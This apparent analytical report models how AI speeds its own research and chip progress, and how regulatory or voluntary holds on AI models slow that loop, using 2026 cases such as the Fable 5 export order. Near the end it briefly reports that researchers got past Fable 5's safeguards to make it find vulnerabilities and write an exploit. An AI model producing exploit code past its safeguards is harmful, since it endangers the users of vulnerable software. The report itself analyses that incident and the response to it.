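Engineers can have new versions of the low-level programs that run on existing chips working within days. Getting more out of existing data centres by scheduling jobs better takes weeks. A better chip design takes a year or more, and better manufacturing takes several years because it usually needs new machines and often new factories.

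### What AlphaEvolve saved

The best public figures for the two fast routes come from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which describes a coding agent of that name. Two of Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one to find better ones. Automatic tests run and score every new version. The agent stores the results and builds on the promising versions in the next round. Because it relies on these tests, it works only on problems whose answers a computer can score.

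AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a speedup of a kernel, a small program that performs one heavily used operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices (tables of numbers), which is most of the arithmetic in training a model. AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster by finding a better way to divide the multiplication into smaller pieces, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also made FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the part of a transformer that relates pieces of text to each other, up to 32.5% faster.

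AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google had been using the rule for more than a year when it announced the system in May 2025.

A 23% gain shrinks to 1% because the kernel is only a small part of the training run. If a kernel takes up a share $s$ of the run and becomes $k$ times as fast, the share of the whole run saved is

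$$s\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

With $k = 1.23$, the bracket is 0.187. Google DeepMind doesn't give $s$, but a saving of 1% implies that the kernel took up about 5% of the run. On a 90-day run that costs $100 million, the saving is about 22 hours, or $1 million. A second 23% speed-up of the same kernel would save only 0.8%, because the kernel would already take up less of the run. Even cutting the kernel's time to zero would save little more than 5%. Speeding up FlashAttention could save more in a model that spends more of its time on attention. If FlashAttention took up a tenth of the run, the 32.5% speed-up would save about 2.5%.

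The saving in engineers' time may matter more in the long run. Experts used to take weeks to optimise a kernel, and AlphaEvolve does it in days of automated experiments. A company can then optimise kernels that were never worth an expert's time, and many savings of 1% add up.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed more results. In two days the agent found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small store of fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also made Google's Spanner database do 20% less extra writing for each piece of data it stores. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

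Klarna's gain is far larger than the 1% on Gemini, probably because Google's engineers had already spent years making Gemini's training efficient. A frontier developer should expect results closer to Google's. Both articles come from the company that sells the tool. They list successes but omit how many searches failed and how much computing power the searches used.

### Chips that AI helped design

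AlphaEvolve has also helped design Google's TPUs, the company's AI chips. It proposed removing unnecessary bits from a matrix multiplication circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. Google DeepMind put the new version into an upcoming chip after strict checks that it still gave correct results. By May 2026 the company was using AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said that a counterintuitive circuit design from the agent was part of the next generation of chips. Neither article gives a figure for how much faster or cheaper the chips became.

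If both articles describe the same circuit, Google was still calling the chip "next-generation" a year after accepting the design. Most of the wait is spent finishing and checking the rest of the design and then manufacturing the chip, and a better circuit doesn't shorten these steps. Suppose a chip takes 24 months from first plan to delivery, including four months for layout. An AI system that does the layout in a day would save about four months. That is a useful gain, but it is only a sixth of the schedule, and any further savings would have to come from other stages.

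The field's longest argument is also about chip layout. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a system trained by reinforcement learning could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, and that its layouts were at least as good as those that human experts took months to produce. Google later named the system AlphaChip and used it for several generations of TPUs.

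Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and tested it in 2023. Commercial software and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, generally produced better layouts. Igor Markov, a researcher at Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, argued that the *Nature* paper left out data and comparisons that readers needed to judge it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in 2024 that Kahng's group had not run the method as described. They said the group had skipped the step in which AlphaChip first practises on other chips, used much less computing power, stopped training too early, and tested it on older kinds of chips.

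These faults are serious if the aim is to judge what Google's own engineers get from AlphaChip, but outsiders can't repeat Google's comparison either, because its chip designs are secret. The TPUs show that AlphaChip's layouts are good enough to manufacture. For AI layout to have made computing cheaper, AlphaChip would also have to beat the best conventional software given the same time and computing power, and the TPUs don't show that.

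There is much less to report in manufacturing. Google DeepMind gives the example of Substrate, a semiconductor company that used AlphaEvolve to make its computational lithography software several times faster. The software calculates how a circuit pattern will print on silicon, and the speedup lets Substrate simulate much larger areas. Better simulations can help engineers decide which experiments to skip, but engineers still have to print wafers to find out whether a process works.

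### What hardware research has achieved without AI

*Takeoff speeds report*, the long write-up of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, compares growth in hardware research with growth in the amount of computation a dollar buys.

| Period | Time for total research spending to double | Time for computation per dollar to double | Doublings per doubling of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 8.2 years | 14 months | 7.1 |
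| 2008–2018 | 12.8 years | 3 years | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, graphics chips only | 12.8 years | 2.5 years | 5.2 |

Computation per dollar on graphics chips grew by about 28% a year. At that rate, the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved on Gemini's training equals about 13 days of ordinary hardware progress, and the 0.7% it recovered in the data centres about nine.

In the model, Davidson used the figure for graphics chips. It suggests a very strong hardware loop if AI can supply the research, but the model also includes two factors that hold the loop back.

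One is physical equipment. In the model, laboratories, test machines and other capital do 30% of the work in hardware research, and people or AI do the rest. In the simplest version,

$$\text{research} = K^{0.3} \times N^{0.7}$$

where $K$ is the equipment and $N$ is the amount of thinking. Ten times the thinking with the same equipment gives five times the research, and a hundred times the thinking gives 25 times. Davidson later made it harder for one input to replace another. In that version, for the economy as a whole, unlimited thinking would raise output only about fourfold while equipment and technology stayed the same.

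The other is that progress depends on the total research done so far, which takes a long time to double. If spending has always grown by 4% a year, about its recent rate, the total is 25 times this year's spending. Suppose annual spending now grows by 17% a year, Davidson's guess for a world that is trying very hard. After ten years, the total is still growing by only about 11% a year. Computation per dollar would then double about every 15 months, compared with every nine months once the total is growing about as fast as annual spending. Davidson estimates that this lag lasts more than ten years.

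AI labour could shorten this lag because it can increase suddenly. If AI suddenly provided ten times the thinking, and so five times the research, the running total would grow by 20% in the first year instead of 4%. Ignoring wasted and duplicated work, the formula implies that computation per dollar would then double in about eight months. Davidson thought the model might be too conservative because it left out sudden jumps, but was referring to jumps in spending, not in AI labour.

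These calculations describe how fast researchers find better designs and processes. Davidson notes that the most relevant research in the short run adapts existing manufacturing processes to AI, while longer-term progress depends on much broader fields such as materials science. AI that is good at circuits but can't speed up materials experiments would therefore help most in the first few years.

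The model also leaves out the possibility that buyers will bid up the price of computing power. Davidson says in a footnote that if AI added trillions of dollars to the economy, demand for chips could push prices back up, and that how much would depend on how quickly factories could expand. Something like this has begun to happen.

### Why prices can rise while chips improve

According to Todd, the price of computing power used to fall by about 30% a year as each generation of chips became more efficient. Around early 2026 it rose by 30% in four months.

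A developer's cost per unit of work is the rent for a chip divided by how much work the chip does in that time. If rent rises 30% and better software doubles the work done per hour, the work becomes 35% cheaper. With the same rent increase but only a 1% improvement in software, it becomes 29% more expensive. AI can therefore make computing more efficient every month while the cost of the work still rises, because rent is rising faster. A company with a fixed budget can then afford fewer experiments.

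Better AI may itself help make computing more expensive. Todd estimates that a chip renting for about $2 an hour can run roughly ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, or 20 cents an hour each. If AI could do everything a remote employee does, companies would be willing to pay far more than that. Todd guesses that the price of computing power could move towards a typical American office wage, about $50 an hour. A stronger software loop would then make each chip both more useful and more expensive.

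Memory is the clearest case of scarcity in 2026. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory next to its processor, or the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The International Energy Agency expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*).

The shortage has spread to ordinary electronics. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) gives the December forecast of the market researcher IDC. Supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the available capacity for the two main kinds of memory chip. IDC expects smartphones to cost 28.7% more on average in 2026 than in 2025, with a further increase of 16.5% the year after. It expects manufacturers to sell about 180 million phones for under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record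 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) had forecast a price rise of 27.6% for 2026.

IDC expects no relief for memory buyers until the second half of 2028, with new capacity going to AI and servers first. High prices have given memory makers a strong incentive to expand, but buyers still face a wait of more than a year and a half. Better circuit design does not remove the need for that memory, although a kernel that uses less of it would help immediately.

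Other parts take longer still. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists bottlenecks for data centres, including advanced packaging (which joins processors to their memory), transformers, gas turbines, grid connections and new transmission lines. The newsletter *The IEA Weighs in* reports lead times of one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines.

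The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 warned that the investment boom could overwhelm electricity grids. According to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Outlook, fewer than 100 large AI projects would need 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. In some of the main markets, the planned data centres would need more power than the current peak demand of all users. Some developers plan to avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas. But the IEA calculates that a reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs, and turbines are scarce. Only 5.6 of the 70 gigawatts of proposed on-site power are under construction.

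Computing has kept growing despite all this. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports the Outlook's forecast that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 485 they used in 2025. By the IEA's estimate, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year, yet AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024 because people use AI more and for harder jobs. Generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question.

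Shortages make the fast routes more valuable. When a company can't get more chips or power for two years, recovering 0.7% of the capacity of its existing machines is one of the few ways to expand. But the fast routes can't replace the slow ones for long, because each kernel and scheduling rule has a limited amount of waste to remove.

### A faster way to multiply matrices

In autumn 2026, OpenAI's AI systems produced new results on matrix multiplication, the operation AI depends on most. The ordinary way to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about $n^{2.81}$ operations, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, in October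 and a paper in November with a proof that no method can do better. OpenAI also wrote out the result for the exponent in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mathematicians outside the company have since found their own proofs of the October result, and Shpilka (2026) wrote out the method as an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

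Maier concludes that the result would not change practical computing at all, even though $n^3$ is a trillion and $n^{2.25}$ is a billion for matrices with 10,000 rows, a realistic size in a large language model. Making training a thousand times cheaper would be by far the largest gain in the history of computing.

The exponent describes only how the work grows as matrices get larger. The real number of operations is $c \times n^{2.25}$, where the constant $c$ can be enormous. The new method needs fewer operations than the ordinary one only when

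$$c\,n^{2.25} < n^3, \quad\text{that is, when } n > c^{4/3}$$

If $c$ were 1,000, the two methods would break even at 10,000 rows. If $c$ were a million, they would break even at 100 million rows, and a single matrix of that size would fill about 20 petabytes. The earlier record methods had the same problem. In theory, an exponent of 2.371 already gave a more than 300-fold saving at 10,000 rows, but nobody trains models with those methods.

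Counting operations can also give a misleading estimate of what a computation costs. Chips have circuits built for ordinary matrix multiplication, and they often spend more time moving numbers to and from memory than multiplying them. FlashAttention became popular because it moves less data, even though it does some calculations twice. A method with fewer multiplications but more complicated steps can easily run slower.

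AlphaEvolve's results include both kinds of gain. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's method needs 49. This was the first improvement in that setting in 56 years, but Google DeepMind reports no saving in training from it. The kernel that cut Gemini's training time does ordinary matrix multiplication, divided up to suit the chip.

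A mathematical discovery would lower the cost of AI if it worked at the sizes that models use and on the chips that developers have. The potential gain is large because matrix multiplication takes up much of training. If it accounted for 80% of a run, a practical method that made all of it 10% faster would save about 7% of the run's time, seven times as much as AlphaEvolve's kernel. The November proof doesn't rule out such a method. It shows that multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices takes at least half a billion multiplications, and the ordinary method uses 2,000 times that many. An AI system can test whether a method that uses fewer multiplications is faster in practice by running it on a chip and timing it.

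## How a delay passes through the loop: calculations

A new model speeds up research only once researchers can use it, so a wait between finishing a model and using it usually costs some progress. For a single hold, the cost is the length of the hold multiplied by the difference in research speed between the new model and the old one:

$$\text{progress lost} = T \times (s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})$$

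$T$ is the length of the hold, and the speeds are multiples of the pace without AI. Greenblatt's formula gives an overall speed of 1.75 if the new model makes staff work four times as fast, and about 1.3 if the older model makes them work twice as fast. A developer that can't use the new model in its research for two months loses 2 × (1.75 − 1.3), or 0.9 months of progress at the pace without AI. With the new model it would make that progress in about half a month, so it ends up about half a month behind.

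The loss depends heavily on what stops during the two months.

| What stops for two months | Months of progress lost, at the pace without AI | Months behind, at the new speed |
|---|---|---|
| Public release only | 0 (directly) | 0 (directly) |
| Research use of the newest model | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Research use of all AI | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| All research and training | 3.5 | 2.0 |

A hold on the newest model can never put the developer further behind than the length of the hold, because the developer still makes some progress with the old model. If the new model makes research only slightly faster than the old one, the developer loses almost no time. If it makes research ten times as fast, a two-month hold puts the developer 1.8 months behind.

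Researchers also need time to learn to use a new model, and some of that learning can happen during a hold. Suppose they need two months to build the checks that let them trust a model with whole experiments. If they can build those checks while they wait for access, a two-month hold may cause very little loss. If they need the model itself to build them, the whole learning period starts two months later and the full loss remains. Developers sometimes impose such holds on themselves, as when OpenAI paused its own staff's access to a model and restored it after strengthening the safeguards.

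The same hold slows research more once AI does more of the work. In Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, human effort on software research grows by about 25% a year and effective compute by about 100%, both as continuous rates. AI adds to the growth of research in proportion to the share of tasks it does, so it contributes more than the extra people only once it does about a quarter of the tasks. Until then, freezing AI use would slow software research less than a hiring freeze of the same length. Davidson notes that the real threshold is somewhat higher, because the tasks still done by humans hold research back.

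### When only the public has to wait

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 note from the AI Futures Project, points out that Anthropic was using Claude Mythos internally from 24 February while the public had no access. This kind of release delay slows the loop only indirectly, through its effects on money, outside researchers and chip designers.

The first indirect effect is lost revenue. Suppose a release delay reduces revenue enough to leave the developer with 5% less research compute for six months. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.45 on compute, algorithms would improve 2.3% more slowly, putting them about four days behind by the end of that period. The drop in compute would also come late, because companies order chips long before they use them. A developer that can borrow against future sales may not have to cut its orders.

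The effect of a delay on investment is harder to predict. In Davidson's model, spending on chips and research starts to grow faster once investors and governments recognise what AI could do, and Davidson expected impressive demonstrations to convince them well before the profits arrived. A release delay could therefore have postponed that faster growth if it had kept them from seeing the first convincing models. A delay matters less once investors are spending heavily.

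The effect on outside researchers is probably larger. With a public model, other companies can automate some of their research or train their models on its outputs. The AI Futures Project note calls this speedup of other companies plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, because it shortens timelines and reduces the leader's advantage. A release delay therefore slows the leader's rivals while the leader continues at full speed. Rivals lose little if they have a model of their own that is nearly as good, or if the public version would have blocked its use for frontier AI research anyway, a restriction Anthropic has begun to try.

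If a model can do nearly all AI research, the note's author would prefer that the company release it before using it for that research. Under such a rule, each day of delay in release would also delay internal use by a day, so the direct loss would no longer be zero.

### A lag that applies to every model

A single hold ends, but a developer might have to wait before using each new improvement, for example because a regulator reviews every model. The growth equation can include such a standing lag. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Without a lag, research labour at time $t$ is proportional to the current level of software, $A(t)$. With a lag of $\tau$ (tau), it is proportional to the level at an earlier time, $A(t-\tau)$. The growth rate of software becomes

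$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,c^{\lambda}A(t)^{\lambda-\beta} \times \left[\frac{A(t-\tau)}{A(t)}\right]^{\lambda}$$

Everything before the multiplication sign is the growth rate without a lag. The bracket compares the software the automated researchers run on with the best software the developer has. The calculations below come from solving this equation directly and are not published results.

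Suppose $\lambda = 0.6$ and the lag is three months. If software doubles every six months, it goes through half a doubling during the lag. The multiplier is $2^{-0.5 \times 0.6}$, or 0.81, so progress is 19% slower than it would be for a developer with equally good software and no lag. If software doubles every six weeks, it doubles twice during the lag. The multiplier is $2^{-2 \times 0.6}$, or 0.44, so progress is 56% slower. The same lag slows progress more when software improves faster, because the models in use are further out of date.

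These figures assume that software doubles every six months or six weeks with the lag in place. If those are the doubling times *without* a lag, the loss is smaller, because slower progress also leaves the models in use less out of date. With $r$ exactly 1, a three-month lag lengthens a six-month doubling time to about 7.1 months, which slows the pace by 16%, and a six-week doubling time to about ten weeks, which slows it by 40%.

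The lag also matters less if chips limit research or if people still do much of it. With a weight of 0.55 on labour, the exponent on the bracket falls from 0.6 to 0.33, and the first two losses shrink from 19% and 56% to 11% and 37%. If AI does only a quarter of the research and labour again has full weight, the exponent is 0.15, and the loss from a three-month lag is about 5% when software doubles every six months. The measured pace of progress already reflects any existing lag, so only additional lag counts.

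### Why a fixed lag prevents infinite growth

Without a lag, the equation gives infinitely good software in a finite time whenever $r$ stays above 1. A fixed lag makes that impossible. With a three-month lag, the AI systems that work from April to June run on software from January to March. If that software was finitely good, the developer has a finite amount of research labour from April to June, which can improve the software only by a finite amount. The same argument applies to every later three-month period.

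A short simulation with $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, so that $r = 1.2$, shows how much difference this makes. It sets no limit on how good software can become. In every case, the first automated researchers start work at month zero. Without a lag, software first doubles after one month. With a lag, each later improvement takes one or three months to reach the automated researchers.

| Months since the start | Improvement with no lag | With a one-month lag | With a three-month lag |
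|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 4-fold |
| 6 | 170-fold | 32-fold | 13-fold |
| 12 | 12-million-fold | 3,100-fold | 200-fold |
| 15 | Infinite | 58,000-fold | 920-fold |

Ten doublings take 7.5 months without a lag, 10.7 months with a one-month lag, and about 15 months with a three-month lag. With the three-month lag, progress slows over the first three months from about one doubling a month to one every two months, even though $r$ is above 1. This happens because the researchers use up the easier improvements while getting no better themselves. The pace then recovers slowly and is still below its starting level after 15 months.

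A single three-month hold at the start slows the developer much less. Suppose the automated researchers stay at their original level for three months, then benefit from everything they have discovered and never wait again. The developer reaches ten doublings after 8.5 months, about one month late, and stays about one month behind from then on. As progress speeds up, however, that lag produces a larger gap in software quality. At month 3 the software is 2.3 times worse than it would have been without the hold, and at month 12 it is 22 times worse.

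The equation also gives a simple rule for the distant future. If progress keeps accelerating, most of the research done so far is very recent, so the current level of software depends mainly on the research labour of the last lag period. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log A(t) \approx \lambda \log A(t-\tau), \quad\text{so}\quad \log A(t) \approx r \log A(t-\tau)$$

With $r$ above 1, the cumulative number of doublings eventually grows by a factor of about $r$ in each lag period. At $r = 1.2$, software that had doubled 1,000 times would double almost 200 more times during the next lag. Forethought estimates that software can improve by another $10^6$-fold to $10^{16}$-fold, or about 20 to 53 doublings, far fewer than 1,000. For the loop's first year or two, the simulation is a better guide than this rule.

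When $r$ is below 1, progress slows down even without a lag, and a lag only makes the doublings come later. Raising $\beta$ to 0.75 lowers $r$ to 0.8. Ten doublings then take about 17 months without a lag and 26 months with a three-month lag, so the lag adds roughly a month per doubling. That extra month matters less as doublings take longer. Thirty doublings take about 16 years without the lag, and the lag adds less than three years.

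Delays that shrink as software improves have a different effect. In Forethought's model of retraining, half of a fixed stock of chips is used to search for better algorithms, and the other half to keep training the AI. Better algorithms make each day of training more productive. The AI's total effective training is 1.6 times its original level after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200. Retraining makes the time to reach infinite software two to three and a half times as long in most of the cases Davidson tried, but it doesn't prevent software from getting there.

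A review with a fixed length, such as 90 days, doesn't get shorter in this way, even if software has begun to double every week. If a regulator instead used AI to speed up its reviews, so that each took half of the current doubling time, the loss would stay at about 19% however fast progress became. Growth in the equation could still become infinite, but about 23% later.

### Delays in published models

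The Full Takeoff Model allows for some delay because its definition of "readily" gives organisations up to a year to adapt their work. But once AI can readily perform a task and there are enough chips to run the AI, the task is automated immediately in the model, and the people who used to do it move straight to the remaining tasks. In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson names regulation, resistance from established companies and the effort of fitting AI into existing work as possible causes of delay, none of which the model includes.

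Davidson expected little delay from such causes in AI research and chip manufacturing, the two industries that matter most for the loop. Delays in the rest of the economy could be much longer. The model's forecasts of economic growth leave them out, and Davidson trusted those forecasts less than the ones about what AI can do. Slow adoption could spread the economic effects of a sudden advance over decades. But if more capable AI is easier to adopt, its economic effects could grow faster than its capabilities.

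Published results from the model don't show the effect of a longer delay, because the model has no input for the time between being able to automate a task and doing so. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which presents a website for trying different inputs, lists four sets of results: two large sets of random runs, a test of how much each input matters, and a comparison of scenarios.

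In the closest test, Davidson ran five scenarios with the effect of AI automation on research and the economy, and again with that effect completely removed. He measured the time from 20% to 100% automation of economic tasks.

| Scenario | Years with AI's help | Years without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| Medium timelines | 5.0 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| Long timelines | 15.7 | 63.6 | 4.1 |
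| Medium, aggressive assumptions | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Medium, conservative assumptions | 27.0 | 46.5 | 1.7 |

Davidson estimates that, overall, AI's help makes the transition about 2.5 times as fast. In the model, even a permanent ban on this use of AI would therefore make the transition take no more than roughly 2.5 times as long, because people could continue the research themselves. In the aggressive scenario, they would need less than a year.

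A user of the website could imitate a standing delay by raising the training computation that each task needs. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a six-month delay is equivalent to about a threefold increase. A fixed increase works only while the growth rate stays the same. If growth rises to a hundredfold a year, six months is equivalent to a tenfold increase, so a threefold increase would understate the delay when it matters most.

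The model could also underestimate the effect of slow adoption, because it treats each task separately. When a company automates one task, it often has to standardise the work around it, which makes the neighbouring tasks easier to automate. Davidson accepts this objection and suggests that a better model would lower the requirements for later tasks once AI had been able to do the earlier ones for a few years. An organisation that is slow to use AI for its first tasks would then fall behind on the later ones too.

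### Catching up after a hold

In the simulation with a single hold, the developer never catches up, because its speed depends only on its own software. In reality, some inputs to research, such as the number of chips and researchers, keep growing during the hold.

Suppose these other inputs make research twice as fast each year for any given level of software. A developer that comes out of a hold half a month behind where it would have been is a quarter of a month behind a year later, because it lost a fixed amount of research and can now do that amount in half the time. This is true whether $r$ is above or below 1. The lag keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, unless the hold also left the developer with something extra to use afterwards.

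Researchers can save up ideas during the hold by planning experiments for the new model to run as soon as it becomes available. The gain is limited if the developer doesn't have enough chips to run the extra experiments at once. The developer can't save up computing time, because an hour in which a chip sits idle is lost. But when the hold ends, it still has any chips it bought in the meantime and any money it didn't spend.

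Catching up is easiest after a ban on larger training runs that does not limit chip production. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the largest run could still grow between tenfold and a thousandfold just by using a larger share of the world's chips. Davidson's best guess was that this share could grow tenfold every two years, though a hundredfold jump in one year was conceivable. If the number of chips also grew at Davidson's central rate, the world would have about 55% more of them by the end of a two-year ban. A developer could then make up much of the lost growth in a single run. Davidson notes that developers could avoid such a jump by scaling up training runs before AI becomes very capable, but that this might bring advanced AI forward by years.

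A ban on using a model in research is harder to make up for. The developer can keep buying chips and training models, but it has to do without the discoveries the new model would have made. Ideas that people find in the meantime help the next model only if they are ready before its training run or the developer can add them later.

### From delayed software to delayed chips

The speed at which a hold affects hardware varies widely. If a model would have found a faster low-level program that cuts the cost of training by 1%, a developer that holds the model for two months loses the equivalent of about 15 hours of its training chips' time. The loss ends as soon as the new program is running.

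For chip designs, the effects of a delay arrive later and last longer. The model in the *Takeoff speeds report* adds each year's production to the existing stock of chips, so a better design spreads gradually. It also has an optional lag between designing a chip and starting to manufacture it.

Suppose a two-month hold on a model delays a new chip by two months, and the new chip does 30% more work than the old one. Davidson assumed that the world's stock of chips was about twice a year's production, so factories make about a twelfth of the existing stock in two months. Because of the delay, those chips are the old kind, and the world ends up with about 2.5% less computing power than it would have had. If a developer's computing power falls by the same proportion, Greenblatt's weights imply that its algorithms improve about 1% more slowly. That loss shrinks as newer chips make up more of the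 stock.

The delay to the chip could also be much shorter or longer than two months. If the chip has to wait for memory anyway, its designers may be able to finish late without delaying production. If they miss the date on which the factory needs a final design, they may have to leave the AI's improvements for the next generation, a year or more later. They could also finish the design without the AI and lose only the improvements they couldn't find themselves.

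The hardware loop already has a built-in lag. Suppose a better design takes 18 months to become chips that run AI researchers, and AI does all the thinking in hardware research. With Davidson's weight of 0.7 on thinking, the lag lowers research effort by 25% if computing power doubles every two and a half years, and by 62% if it doubles every nine months. An extra two months of review for every model that chip designers use would lower research effort by a further 3% in the first case and 10% in the second.

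Hardware progress also responds slowly because it depends on all the research done so far, and Davidson found that it responds even more slowly when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. With spending growing by 4% a year and no duplication, the total research done so far equals 25 years of research at the current rate. With $\lambda = 0.6$, useful research has grown by only 2.4% a year and the total equals about 42 years' worth, so extra research takes longer to change the total's growth.

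Ten years after spending starts to grow by 17% a year, computation per dollar doubles every 20 months with $\lambda = 0.6$, instead of every 15. The final pace is the same in both cases because Davidson chose the other inputs to match the historical record, but reaching it takes two thirds longer with $\lambda = 0.6$.

Because of the same slow response, a short hold on chip designers' use of AI takes effect gradually. If AI would have made hardware research five times as productive, a two-month hold loses designers about eight months of research at the old rate, or 2.7% of the total when nothing is wasted. In Davidson's model, that eventually leaves computation per dollar about 13% lower on any given date than it would have been without the hold. The designers are 1.6 months behind at the new pace, but the first chips affected may not reach a data centre until a year or two after the hold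 ends.

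## What actual delays have shown

In 2026 the US government interrupted the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic voluntarily held back another. Most or all of the developers' own researchers could keep using the models, so we can learn more from these cases about delays to release than about delays to internal use.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one.

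Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it would need an export licence to give either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off every customer's access to both models that evening. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Fortune (2026).

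The order also affected some of Anthropic's own researchers because it covered the company's foreign employees, as Anthropic confirmed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic has many foreign employees, according to the journalist Albergotti in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). Permanent residents were exempt. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic and holds a green card. Employees who were citizens or green-card holders could therefore lawfully keep using both models, but Anthropic did not say in either announcement whether they did.

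The order was therefore a government-imposed delay on internal use for part of the staff. Albergotti warned that applying the same rule to every developer might make it illegal to build frontier models, because so many foreigners work on them. The order itself was narrower, since it named two finished models and left foreign staff free to work with the others. A lasting order that also covered each new model would be much closer to what Albergotti feared, because foreign researchers could no longer test or improve the systems they were hired to build.

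The government let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June (Fortune, 2026) and lifted the remaining controls four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests and passes them to Opus 4.8, so customers still get the older model for those requests.

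### Why the hold left no visible trace

Later measurements show no dip in Anthropic's progress. METR estimated a doubled pace for a period that includes the weeks of the hold, and thought that two weeks after the hold the company might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

But these measurements are too coarse to detect a 19-day hold. At its recent pace, Anthropic gains about 1.5 points on the AECI in 19 days. Two models that are probably versions of each other can differ by more than that. Anthropic could have stopped all research for those 19 days without a clear effect on METR's chart.

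The real loss was probably far smaller. At the research speeds in the earlier single-hold example, a developer that lost its newest model for 19 days would end up about five days behind, and less if only some of its staff lost access. Anthropic's researchers also still had Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists scores of 77.8% for Mythos Preview and 80.3% for Mythos 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks. If the two models are as close at research, the staff who had to go back to the older one lost little.

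Anthropic's code records are no more sensitive to the hold's effects. The eightfold increase in code that Kwa (2026) analysed was for the second quarter of 2026, which included almost all of the hold. Even so, the increase was larger than the first quarter's. If the hold had cut code output by 25% while it lasted, the quarter's average would have been only 5% lower, and the increase without the hold would have been about 8.4-fold. Nobody could separate that difference from the effects of other changes in those months, when Anthropic was also adopting new models and moving staff between teams.

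Anthropic could learn more from its own records, because the order divided its staff for reasons unrelated to their work. If the American staff kept the new models, the company could compare how many experiments each group finished before, during and after the hold, much like the randomised trials that researchers have proposed. Nineteen days is short for this, and because the groups work on the same projects, a foreign researcher could have benefited from a colleague's access. The comparison would still measure a new model's value to AI researchers more directly than anything published so far, but Anthropic has not published one.

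### A two-week preview and a 30-day order

On 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Everyone else had to wait until 9 July. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited access at the government's request, and it objected to the arrangement becoming permanent. The government had by then announced a plan for evaluating new models but had not settled the details, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

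OpenAI's researchers were already using GPT-5.6 during internal testing, so they did not have to wait for its release. During that testing, the average active researcher generated more than twice as much text per day with AI as at the peak for GPT-5.5. The new model was also much better at the work that matters for the software loop. It scored 57.9 on OpenAI's index of AI research tasks, which include debugging and improving another model, while GPT-5.5 scored 41.7. The researchers would have lost this advantage if the government had also asked for an internal hold. The 13-day release delay postponed some revenue, but it is unlikely to have had a measurable effect on research that summer.

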